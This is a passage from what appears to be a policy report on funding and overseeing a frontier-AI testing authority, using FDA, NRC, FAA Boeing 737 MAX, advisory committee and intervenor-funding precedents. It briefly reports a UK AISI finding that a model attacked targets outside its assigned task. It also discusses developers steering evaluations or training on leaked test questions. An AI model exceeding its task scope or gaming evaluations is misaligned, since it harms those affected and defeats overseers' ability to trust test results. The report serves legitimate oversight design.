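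That result is less decisive than it looks, because the researchers calculated the years of life saved by dividing the money gained by $100,000 per year, rather than by observing patients living longer. Sales are a poor guide to a drug's value if doctors overestimate how well it works, as they did with the antidepressants that Turner and colleagues studied. The harm estimate also leaves out dangerous drugs that stayed on the market. The study is still good evidence that speed saved lives overall. Carpenter's findings are compatible with that, since a law can do more good than harm and still cause bad decisions in the last few weeks before a deadline.

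### Separating the fee from the deadline

The 1992 act introduced fees and deadlines together, so comparing the years before and after it cannot separate their effects. Congress's auditors found in 2002 that the share of new drugs withdrawn for safety reasons rose only slightly, from 3.1% in the eight years before 1993 to 3.5% in the eight years after. The extra reviewers may have offset any damage the deadlines did.

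In Carpenter's comparison of early and late approvals, the companies in both groups paid into the same fee system, so the fees cannot easily explain why one group of drugs did worse. In an earlier study, from 2003, Carpenter and other colleagues found that the FDA worked faster when it had more staff, and that it made little difference whether fees or taxes paid for them. Together these results suggest that tight deadlines are a greater risk to an AI authority than charging developers for its reviewers' time. They provide less evidence about the influence companies gain by negotiating the deadlines.

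The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charged fees for decades without the deadlines it now faces. Since 1990, Congress has required it to recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and fees now cover more than four-fifths. Companies pay an annual charge for operating reactors, and applicants pay by the hour. In the 2025 fiscal year, the hourly rate was $318, or $148 for applicants with advanced reactors. A review that took 100,000 hours would cost $31.8 million at the full rate and $14.8 million at the reduced one.

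The NRC charges applicants by the hour, but a long review does not make the agency richer, because Congress sets its budget and the fees mostly repay the Treasury. Hourly fees do give applicants a reason to complain about every extra question. The NRC's new cap on the fees for each review limits an applicant's bill, but someone else must pay if a difficult design needs more work than the cap covers.

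### The 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied on manufacturers' employees for decades because it has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually, but from 2009 Boeing chose and managed its own. Around 1,500 Boeing employees had authority to act for the FAA, and the FAA office that supervised them had about 45 people.

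The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the tail surface by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The new version relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle of the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

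Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but the Transportation Department's inspector general found that key certification engineers did not. Boeing had not sent them revised safety documents. The FAA had treated MCAS as a minor feature and left much of the approval work to Boeing's own unit, and nobody reopened that decision after the change.

A House committee investigation in 2020 found that Boeing had also withheld the result of a 2012 simulator test. Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a faulty activation of MCAS within four seconds, but in the test one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the result but did not report it. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of those who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

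Boeing also had a commercial reason to avoid extra pilot training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. In November 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX discovered that MCAS now worked at low speed. Boeing later admitted that he and a colleague had misled the FAA group that decided on training. The group left MCAS out of its report, and most pilots had never heard of the system.

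On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA calculated that December that, without a repair, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the MCAS software. On 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. In both crashes a faulty sensor reading had set off MCAS. Countries around the world grounded the 737 MAX, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again until November 2020.

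Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Only $244 million of that was a criminal penalty, and most of the rest went to airlines. A jury acquitted Boeing's chief technical pilot the following year.

Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each new manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and the manufacturer's managers may not interfere with that work. Manufacturers must disclose important information about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The FAA also has to examine the assumptions behind a new safety-critical feature before it delegates approval. These changes deal with most of what went wrong with MCAS, but the employees still work for the manufacturer. In 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing managers still had opportunities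 to retaliate against these employees.

In September 2025 the FAA tried another way of keeping control. It let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some new 737 MAX aircraft, but only in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks. If inspectors keep finding faults in their weeks that Boeing doesn't find in its weeks, the FAA has grounds to take the work back.

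An AI authority could delegate routine checks in the same way, such as confirming that test logs are complete, but it should keep tests of a new dangerous capability for its own staff. It should also take delegated work back whenever a developer makes a model much more capable or gives it new tools. The FAA failed to do this when Boeing changed MCAS.

### What governments spend on testing AI

CAISI's $10 million allocation is the same as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget nearer $15 million because it counts half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. It estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including a salary of $195,200. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 technical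 employees and nothing else.

| Body | Annual budget | Staff | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million from Congress, about $15 million with the loan | No published count; $10 million would pay for about 28 technical staff | About $195,000 at the top of the ordinary federal scale |
| UK AISI | About $80 million | More than 100 technical staff | Mostly £65,000 to £145,000 for technical jobs, plus pension |
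| EU AI Office | No separate figure for model testing | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and policy staff | From roughly €4,000 a month for specialists on contract |

The British budget is inferred from an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), which puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. UK AISI has recruited its chief scientist and other leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a government can attract such people, but it asks them to take a very large pay cut. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee.

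The Trump administration has asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI in the 2027 fiscal year. The Institute for Progress estimates that a minimal version of CAISI would need $26 million. That version could run basic tests of new models but would have little time for other work. The institute thinks CAISI needs $84 million to do everything the administration has assigned it. A bill that the House Science Committee approved would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million a year, the average in his original draft, but he withdrew an amendment to provide it.

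More money would not make CAISI independent of the White House. In April its director lost the job within days of being hired, and the next one resigned after a few months. CAISI stopped publishing its research during the summer. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, plans to move three of its senior officials to the White House. ABC News reports that some people expect this to give CAISI more prominence and money, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to suit the industry. Either could happen, but a reviewer whose career depends on the White House has a reason not to displease it, even if someone else pays the salary.

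### Anthropic's offer of staff and computing power

Under Anthropic's offer, its technical staff would work beside government evaluators testing an unreleased model. Anthropic would also set up teams for research the government considers important and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing.

CAISI would probably get better results with help from Anthropic's engineers, since outsiders can lose weeks looking for the right settings. A small agency that refused such help to protect its independence would test the model badly. But a developer's employees can also steer a test without lying, for example by suggesting that evaluators spend their time on a risk the model handles well. If CAISI came to rely on Anthropic's engineers, the company could later weaken the agency's testing simply by moving them to other work.

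CAISI could limit this by choosing the tasks and grading the answers itself, and by using Anthropic's engineers only to fix software and comment on its methods. If their advice changed a score, the report could give both scores. This would help avoid the Boeing problem, because Anthropic's staff would help the reviewers but have no authority to approve anything.

The computing power is less of a worry if the government decides how to use it. But if the tests run on Anthropic's own machines, Anthropic might see the questions and could then train a later model on them, by accident or on purpose. The government could avoid that by renting computers with money from the developers. An agency should not need to borrow computers, even if it is short of skilled people and may have to borrow staff. The Institute for Progress budgets for computing at only 8% of the cost of staff and overheads. A typical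 successful run in UK AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so 1,000 such runs would cost $168,000.

### Three ways to pay for 200 reviewers

Employing 200 reviewers at $400,000 each, including overheads, would cost an AI authority $80 million a year, close to the Institute for Progress's estimate for a fully equipped CAISI. If five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $16 million. In September 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. If that unaudited figure is roughly right, OpenAI's share would be about 0.02% of its revenue. Developers can afford to pay for their own supervision, but it is harder to collect the money without giving them a say in how the authority uses it.

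The authority could charge for each application. If the five developers submitted a total of 20 models a year, each application would cost $4 million, slightly less than the FDA charged in 2025. But if they submitted only 12 at that fee, the authority would collect $48 million and could pay only 120 of its 200 reviewers. Developers could also cut their bills by describing new models as minor updates. And the authority would lose money whenever it persuaded a developer to abandon a dangerous model before applying. The FDA's move towards annual fees has made its income steadier.

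A pooled levy would avoid these problems by charging every developer a yearly amount, regardless of how many models it submitted. If all developers paid equal shares, one with $500 million in revenue would pay 3.2% of it. As with audits, sharing the cost in proportion to revenue would be fairer, but the authority would then depend on one or two very large developers for funding.

American bank supervision shows why a regulator's dependence on fees could matter. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and Washington Mutual alone supplied 12% to 15% of its revenue. A Senate investigation found that the office had recorded hundreds of weaknesses at the bank over several years without taking strong action. Fees were probably only part of the reason, because banks could also switch to a different supervisor. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008,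 and Congress later abolished the office. With five AI developers, each would supply 20% of the authority's income even if they all paid equal shares. Developers should not be able to choose another authority, and the Treasury should cover the gap if one of them stops paying.

Paying reviewers from general taxation would remove their financial tie to developers. It also seems fair, since the whole public benefits if a review prevents a catastrophe. But Congress has to approve the money every year, and it gave CAISI the same $10 million three years in a row while the models became far more capable. The White House can also propose a smaller budget for an agency whose findings it dislikes.

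A levy proportional to revenue seems the best of the three. Congress should write the formula into permanent law, so that the authority never has to bargain with developers to keep its staff, and set any deadlines separately. The levy should go to the authority's general budget rather than to named reviewers. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that under Anthropic's draft bill, developers might pay the salaries of the evaluators who judge whether to halt a model. That could recreate part of the conflict of interest in Gujarat's old audit system.

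## Advisory committees as a second reading of the evidence

Even a reviewer paid from taxes or a levy works for an agency whose leaders may want a particular answer. An advisory committee of outside experts can give a second opinion before the agency decides. The FDA and the NRC both use such committees, and neither has to follow their advice.

### How an FDA committee meeting works

The FDA usually decides for itself whether a drug needs a committee meeting. It has standing committees for fields such as cancer and psychiatry, and it appoints their members, who are mostly doctors and scientists from outside the agency. It can add temporary members for a particular meeting. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found that half the participants in 88 meetings were temporary. In theory, the FDA could use these appointments to get the vote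 it wants. The temporary members' recommendations matched the FDA's later action slightly more often than the permanent members' did (87.5% against 80.7%), but a gap that small could be due to chance.

Before the meeting, the company and the FDA normally each write a briefing paper, and the FDA publishes both. Committee members work from these papers and, unlike the agency's statisticians, do not re-analyse the patient data. At the meeting, the company and then FDA reviewers present their cases, and members question both. Patients and other members of the public can also speak. Members then discuss the FDA's questions, vote simultaneously and explain their votes.

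The wording of a question can limit what a regulator learns from a committee's vote. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the cancer drug selinexor. The FDA asked its advisers whether approval should "be delayed" until a trial had finished. They voted 8 to 5 for delay, according to MedCity News (2019), and the FDA approved the drug anyway. The vote did not show whether the advisers thought the drug was ineffective or just wanted to wait.

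In April 2026 the FDA asked its cancer committee whether AstraZeneca's drug camizestrant had shown a meaningful benefit when patients switched to it before their cancer grew. Members voted 6 to 3 that it had not, after focusing on the lack of evidence that patients lived longer, a question the trial had not been designed to settle. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer official, thought a broader discussion of how to test early switching would have been more useful, according to McKenzie's *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*.

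### Aducanumab and the question nobody asked

In November 2020 an FDA committee considered aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had run two large trials with the same design and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. When it later analysed a fuller set of data, it found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, high-dose patients had declined slightly more. Biogen argued that too few patients in that trial had received enough full doses.

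Tristan Massie, the FDA's statistical reviewer, was not persuaded. He pointed out that there was at best one positive trial, that an identical trial contradicted it, and that both had ended early. Biogen had also developed its explanation after seeing the results. Massie thought the FDA needed another trial before it could decide.

Senior officials in the FDA's neurology office found the positive trial persuasive. The FDA and Biogen produced a joint briefing document instead of the usual separate papers. It favoured the drug and put Massie's dissent in an appendix. Committee members first voted on whether the positive trial, considered without regard to the failed one, was strong evidence. Eight voted no, one voted yes and two were uncertain. In the last vote, on whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, ten voted no and one was uncertain.

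The FDA approved aducanumab on 7 June 2021 for a different reason. Under the agency's accelerated approval route, a drug can be approved for its effect on a biological measure if that effect is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. In both trials, aducanumab had removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and officials judged that this would probably slow the disease. At the November meeting, officials had told committee members that they were not using amyloid as such a measure, so the committee never voted on the reasoning behind the approval.

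Three committee members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited its coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials. Biogen dropped the drug in 2024 without completing the follow-up trial the FDA had required, so it remains unclear whether aducanumab helps patients. The committee did not stop the approval, but doctors and insurers could read its objections and Massie's before deciding whether to use or pay for the drug.

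### How often the FDA follows the vote

The FDA rarely departs so openly from its advisers. Zhang and colleagues' *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019) examined 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015. The FDA went against the committee in 22% of cases. It was stricter than the committee in three-quarters of those, mainly because committees vote in favour more often than against. MedCity News reports that the FDA was stricter after 23% of favourable votes and more lenient after 19% of unfavourable ones, which suggests it was only slightly more cautious than its advisers.

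Daval and colleagues found that the FDA's actions matched 88% of advisory committee votes from 2010 to 2021. When the FDA and a committee disagreed about a new drug, the FDA was usually more lenient. By November 2022, it had approved 20 of the 60 new drugs that committees had voted against, and had not approved five of the 147 they had supported.

Much of the difference from Zhang's result comes from how long the researchers tracked the drugs after the vote. One year after the vote, the FDA had approved 12% of the drugs with a negative vote and had not yet approved 15% of those with a positive one. Companies that failed at first often returned with new data, and the median time from a negative vote to approval was 700 days. The FDA rarely asked the committee to review the new data. Committees voted again on six drugs they had originally rejected, and voted in favor of all six.

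A high rate of agreement does not prove that committees influence decisions. Daval and colleagues note that the advisers may persuade the FDA, they may predict what it was going to do anyway, or the FDA may have arranged the committee to favour its own view. An authority could learn more by having its reviewers record a provisional decision before each meeting. If those decisions never changed afterwards, the committee would be adding little beyond publicity.

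### Fewer meetings

FDA drug committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. The share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from more than half in 2010 to 6% in 2021, according to an earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite. RAPS reports that the researchers who compiled such figures have questioned whether the FDA has clear and stable criteria for choosing which drugs to refer.

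The FDA held only seven advisory committee meetings in 2025, all before August, and went against the vote after three of them, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. It approved two drugs after negative votes and refused one after a positive vote. Between 2020 and 2024, it went against 16% of votes. At that rate, the chance of three or more disagreements in seven meetings is about 9%, so the drop in meetings is stronger evidence of a change than the disagreements are.

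George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said in September 2025 that advisory committee meetings on individual drugs were unnecessary and a lot of work. He appeared to retract this before resigning in November. Fierce Biotech's *FDA to end 9-month advisory committee drought with April review* reports that another senior official complained that companies recruit sympathetic speakers and that some committee members arrive unprepared. Both problems are real, but an agency could address them by requiring speakers to disclose who paid for their travel and by choosing members more carefully.

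The FDA's drug advisory committees resumed meeting in April 2026 after a nine-month gap. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reports that in July a panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides despite little evidence that they are safe or effective. FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest on the panel, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. In September the agency began a nationwide search for new committee members (FDA, 2026).

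### Members' financial ties

Zhang and colleagues found no link between members' conflicts of interest and disagreement with the FDA. That is weak evidence that the conflicts are harmless, because the FDA might agree with a biased committee. In 2014 the economist Genevieve Pham-Kanter tested for bias more directly by comparing the votes of nearly 1,400 members between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial ties were to the company seeking approval had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favor as members with no ties. Members who sat on advisory boards only for that company had five times the odds. If half of the members without ties vote for a drug, these ratios imply that about 60% of the first group and 83% of the second would vote for it.

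Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such bias. Ties may also rarely change the outcome of a vote. Peter Lurie and colleagues at the consumer group Public Citizen reported in 2006 that removing members with conflicts would not have reversed the majority at any of the meetings they studied.

Payments can also come after the vote. In 2018 the journal *Science* examined 107 doctors who had advised the FDA and found that 40 had later received more than $10,000 in income or research support from the makers of drugs their committees had backed, or from competitors. A member who hopes for such payments has nothing to disclose when voting.

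In April 2025 the FDA said it would limit the appointment of drug company employees as members of its advisory committees. Industry representatives on drug committees already had no vote, so the change does little about voting members' conflicts of interest.

### The reactor safeguards committee

The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) has a more secure position because Congress gave it a statutory role in 1957. The NRC must send it applications for new power reactors, whereas the FDA can usually choose not to consult a committee. According to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, the committee has a technical branch that prepares members for reviews and deals with applicants and the agency's staff. The committee gives its conclusions in public letters, and a member's remarks at a meeting count only as personal opinion.

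Members also have much more time for the work than FDA advisers. PolicyRisk's *Join NRC's Unpaid Nuclear Safety Brain Trust*, a summary of a 2026 recruitment notice, puts the work at about 100 days a year. Members need a security clearance and may have to sell shares or give up contracts. The NuScale review suggests that the extra time can help, since the committee discussed boron dilution before the company recorded its errors.

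President Trump's 2025 order on nuclear regulation required the NRC to cut the committee's work to the legal minimum. The NRC published a rule to do so on 17 November 2026. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum*. The committee will concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. It will no longer automatically review licence renewals or regularly review the NRC's safety research. It will also lose the power to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days.

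The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change, and it makes sense for nine part-time experts to spend less time on routine matters. But someone has to decide what is novel before the committee looks. The boron problem arose in a new design, so the committee could still have examined it, but the corrosion at Davis-Besse was in a plant that had run for decades and might not have counted as novel. The change would also save little, about $390,000 a year by the NRC's estimate.

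*House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* (Keith, 2026) reports that the House passed a bill in November to write similar limits into law. A supporter of the bill said the committee should focus on new safety issues it had not already acted on, according to EIN Presswire's *Energy Subcommittee Advances Six Bills to Support Safe and Reliable Nuclear Power*. That restriction would suit frontier AI badly, because a safeguard that was adequate for one model may fail for a more capable successor.

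### A committee for frontier models

A committee on frontier models would add little if it read only the developer's report and the authority's summary. Its members should be able to open any test log in the submission, and they should have their own staff to search the files. Reviewers at the authority should also be able to send dissents directly to the committee. Massie's objections reached the aducanumab committee, but FDA officials withheld their doubts about study 3014 from the advisers reviewing Ketek.

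Because some of those logs would concern weapons or classified cyber tests, the voting members would need security clearances. Clearances can take months, so the authority would have to arrange them before a model arrived. The committee could discuss weapons in private and everything else in public, and publish its votes on both.

No voting member should receive income or free computing from a developer, or own its shares. Former employees may hold shares worth millions that they cannot easily sell while the company is private, so this rule would exclude some of the people who know most about the models. They could still give evidence without voting. A ban on payments from developers for two years after a member leaves would address the problem that *Science* found.

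The authority could draft the questions the committee votes on, but any three members should be able to add one. If an authority had asked only whether GPT-6 Astra could help criminals hack, members without this power could not have voted on UK AISI's finding that the model attacked targets outside its task. If the authority changed its grounds for approval after the meeting, as the FDA did with aducanumab, it should have to consult the committee again.

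When the authority overrules the committee, it should publish its reasons within 30 days, with secret details removed. In an emergency, the committee might not have time to meet before the authority acts. In the Claude Fable 5 case, a committee could have examined Amazon's report the week after the government's order and published its view of the evidence.

If developers submitted 20 models a year, nine members each working 100 days a year would have only five days per model, too few to study every one closely. If the committee took only the four most important, each member would have 25 days per model. The law should require a meeting when a model first reaches a new level of danger or when the authority's reviewers disagree. It should also let the committee call other meetings itself, so that the authority can't avoid advice it expects to dislike.

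The closest existing body is the EU's Scientific Panel. The European Commission appointed 60 independent experts to it for two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. The panel advises on general-purpose models, including how to evaluate them and which ones pose risks to the EU as a whole. It has a short track record, having held its second regular meeting on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

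| What the committee needs | FDA drug committees | Reactor safeguards committee | EU Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw results | Mostly briefing papers | Application and staff evaluation, including confidential parts | Can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer |
| Clearances | Rarely relevant | Required | Not required by the AI Act |
| No income from applicants | FDA screens members but can grant waivers | Members may have to sell shares or end contracts | Members must be independent of AI providers and declare their interests publicly |
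| Choice of questions | FDA writes them | Broad within a review, but narrower under the new rule | Can warn the Commission on its own initiative |
| Published reasons when overruled | FDA publishes its reviews of drugs it approves | NRC staff usually reply by public letter | No duty under the AI Act |

The panel does best on independence and on choosing its own questions. But the Commission can decline to act on its warnings. The panel also has no approval decision to advise on, so it may not look at a model until after release. The Commission could address the first weakness without a new law by promising to publish a reply to every warning.

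The main US proposals rely on individual testers instead. The FRONTIER Act would have independent verification organisations review developers, as Saxena reports, and Anthropic's draft bill would use evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts. A committee could compare a tester's report with the developer's and the government's results, and question all three together.

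## Funded intervenors as opponents of the applicant's evidence

Members of an advisory committee can question an applicant, but an intervenor's job is to prove it wrong. In 1972, intervenors at a US hearing on reactor safety brought out doubts that the government's own experts had held for up to two years.

### What an intervenor can do

Anyone can send the NRC a comment on a reactor application, but a commenter cannot demand documents or question a witness. An intervenor, like the applicant, is a party to the case. It can obtain relevant documents from the other parties, call its own experts and challenge the witnesses of both the applicant and the regulator. Since the NRC narrowed the right to question witnesses in 2004, licensing board members ask the questions in most cases, and a party needs their permission to cross-examine.

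An intervenor can also appeal. *NRC v. Texas* (2025) concerned a licence to store nuclear waste in Texas. The state had sent comments, and a local landowner, Fasken, had tried to intervene. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the NRC rejected Fasken's request because it failed to raise a material dispute. The Supreme Court ruled that only the applicant or a successful intervenor counts as a party, so neither Texas nor Fasken could challenge the licence in court.

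An intervenor admitted to a proceeding may still not get a hearing on its concerns. In 1971 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised 31 safety objections to the Pilgrim reactor near Boston. According to the court opinion on Justia, the licensing board rejected 17 of them, sent one to a hearing, and treated ten as attacks on the regulator's rules, which the board had no power to change. The group waived the other three.

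### The emergency core cooling hearings

If a cooling pipe breaks in a nuclear reactor, an emergency system must flood the core with water within about a minute. In late 1970 government engineers in Idaho tested a small model of this system, and steam swept the emergency water out through the broken pipe. The computer programs used to design reactors had not predicted this. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, responded in June 1971 with interim rules for the system that every reactor in operation or awaiting a licence could meet.

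In December 1971 the licensing board for another reactor, Indian Point 2, told the AEC that it had serious questions about the interim rules. To avoid repeating the argument in every case, the AEC held one national hearing, which opened in January 1972. Ford and Kendall (1974), who led the challenge, list their opponents as the AEC's staff, four reactor manufacturers and 18 electricity companies. Sixty citizens' groups formed a coalition against them, with the Union of Concerned Scientists as its technical arm. Daniel Ford was an economics graduate in his twenties, and Henry Kendall was a physicist who had never worked on reactors.

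The AEC refused to let the coalition subpoena documents or people, but released many staff memos when the coalition threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act. In one memo, written four weeks before the interim rules came out, two AEC specialists warned that the computer programs could not predict the cooling system's performance well enough to support licensing. One of them, Robert Colmar, testified that the rules were "a triumph of hope over reason".

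*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, an account written soon after the hearings and sympathetic to the intervenors, quotes much of the questioning. The coalition's lawyer, Myron Cherry, asked whether any member of the task force behind the rules was unable to personally support the official testimony. Norman Lauben reluctantly raised his hand and explained that if one value in the calculations were 20% lower, a cooling system that met the rules might fail to prevent a meltdown. Other witnesses said the measurements were uncertain by at least that much. The head of the task force disagreed with Lauben but, when Cherry asked, said that Lauben understood the problem better than he did.

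P. L. Rittenhouse, a metallurgist from the government's Oak Ridge laboratory, submitted bland written testimony, but under questioning he criticised the rules and read out the names of 28 colleagues who he said shared his concerns. A reviewer with only the written testimony would not have known about the colleagues or the concerns.

Ford and Kendall readily admitted that the government's engineers knew more about reactors than they did. Their advantage over the engineers was that they could speak freely. One of the two people who wrote the critical memo lost his post as a branch chief in January 1972. An Idaho safety manager who testified that headquarters had inhibited open discussion of safety later lost his post, although officials denied that this was a reprisal. An AI law that let intervenors question a developer's staff would need to protect those witnesses.

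The AEC issued its final rules in December 1973. They lowered the maximum temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel from 2,300°F to 2,200°F, the limit that NuScale later had to meet, and filled some of the gaps the hearing had exposed. Kendall called the changes largely "cosmetic", because nobody had yet shown that the cooling systems would work. The AEC had already told its licensing boards in autumn 1972 to disregard the cooling question and proceed with 17 new plants. Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975) records that an appeals court later upheld the AEC's refusal to shut down 20 plants or reduce their power.

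The hearings probably did more to change the regulator. In 1973 a new AEC chairman took reactor safety research away from Milton Shaw, who had been unable to say which documents supported his testimony. Congress split the AEC the following year and gave its regulatory work to the new NRC, though critics had objected long before the hearings that the AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

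### Who pays the challenger

An electricity company can usually recover the cost of a licensing case from its customers. Other companies can deduct it from their taxable income, so at the federal rate of 21%, a $1 million bill costs a profitable company $790,000. A challenger has no such income. If a hearing prevented $20 million of harm spread over a million people, each would gain $20, so none would have a financial reason to spend $1 million on lawyers and experts. The Union of Concerned Scientists relied on people who could donate their time, but teaching and research kept its scientists away from much of the hearing.

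Governments have tried several ways of paying challengers.

| Scheme | Who pays | When | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| California utility cases | The utility, which recovers the cost from customers | After the decision | The challenger made a substantial contribution and would otherwise suffer financial hardship |
| Canadian nuclear regulator | The regulator | It approves a sum beforehand and reimburses expenses later | Local interest, Indigenous knowledge or rights, or useful information |
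| US Federal Trade Commission, from 1975 | Taxpayers | It approved a sum beforehand and reimbursed expenses later | The proceeding needed a view that nobody else would adequately represent, and the challenger could not afford to take part |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Nobody, because Congress forbids it | – | – |

California's scheme can pay for substantial work. The state utility regulator's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (CPUC, 2026) lists a $3.09 million claim made in February 2025 by The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, for its part in a group of linked cases. But a challenger has to cover its own costs first and may never be repaid. The list for August 2026 includes a claim for $403,164 that had been waiting since December 2024. The test also favours arguments that the regulator accepts, so a group that correctly identified a danger might get nothing if the regulator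 ignored the warning.

In Canada, challengers know how much they can spend before they start, but the sums are small. CNSC's *Participant Funding Program decision* (2024) awarded a total of C$105,626 for reviews of one report on Canadian Nuclear Laboratories' sites. By the Institute for Progress's estimate, that would pay for less than three months of one CAISI technical employee's time. The regulator does fund its critics, including the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, which received an award to review a licence application and submit a written intervention, according to the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database. But participants in Canadian nuclear hearings generally cannot cross-examine witnesses, so the funding supports something closer to an expert comment.

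The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, funded participants in hearings on new rules. The Comptroller General's *Fiscal Controls in the Federal Trade Commission's Public Participation Program* (1979) found that the FTC had committed about $1.9 million to 64 participants in 18 proceedings, an average of about $29,000 each. FTC auditors had disallowed only about 3% of the spending they checked, but the agency had no specific criteria for deciding who could not afford to take part.

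Boyer (1981) evaluated the programme in *Funding Public Participation In Agency Proceedings* and found that funded participants performed as competently as unfunded ones. He could not determine whether the funded participants had changed the final rules, because there was no objective way to measure their influence. The case for funding therefore rests partly on particular hearings, such as the one on core cooling, where no such programme supported the challengers.

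Tobias's *Great Expectations and Mismatched Compensation* counts 14 US agencies that paid members of the public to take part in their proceedings. Most payments had stopped by the early 1980s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) declined to make such payments in 1976, saying that it lacked the authority and that an unelected body should not spend public money on private viewpoints without Congress's express approval. In a 1992 spending law, Congress barred the NRC from paying intervenors and extended the ban to future spending laws of the same kind. A bill from Senator Markey's office (2025) would create a compensation programme for NRC licensing cases. It had not advanced beyond introduction by early 2026, according to AIP's *NRC Office of Public Engagement and Participation Act of 2025* (2025).

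### Delay, duplication and regular recipients

Opponents of funding say it pays people to slow decisions down. The core cooling case took nearly two years from the opening of the hearing to the final rules, but the hearing sessions took only about six months of that, and the AEC went on licensing reactors in the meantime. Hard cases also tend to attract intervenors, so comparing contested and uncontested cases would exaggerate the delay that intervenors cause.

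Keeping challengers out does not guarantee a quick decision either. The NRC refused to admit Fasken and issued the Texas waste licence in 2021, but the lawsuits lasted until the Supreme Court's ruling in June 2025. Fasken and Texas lost because they were not parties to the licensing proceeding, so the Court did not have to decide whether the NRC had the power to issue the licence.

Duplication is easier to control. The FTC could fund only people whose views nobody else would adequately represent. The 60 groups in the cooling case shared a lawyer and a technical team, and an authority could require challengers with similar objections to do the same.

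Better evidence supports the complaint that a few regular participants take most of the money. Under California's separate scheme for challenges to insurance prices, one group, Consumer Watchdog, received $1.43 million in 2025, or 97% of the total (Araullo, *Consumer Watchdog received 97% of California intervenor fees in 2025, data shows*). An insurers' representative said that the group had written the law to benefit itself (quoted in The Answer San Diego, *‘Rewarding delay:’ CA insurance ‘intervenor’ collected big fees in ‘25*). At the FTC, 11 of the 22 participants funded in the 1978 fiscal year had received money in an earlier year. Critics called the programme a "slush fund" for groups that agreed with the agency. This charge was harder to answer because the bureau that drafted many of the proposed rules had at first also overseen the awards.

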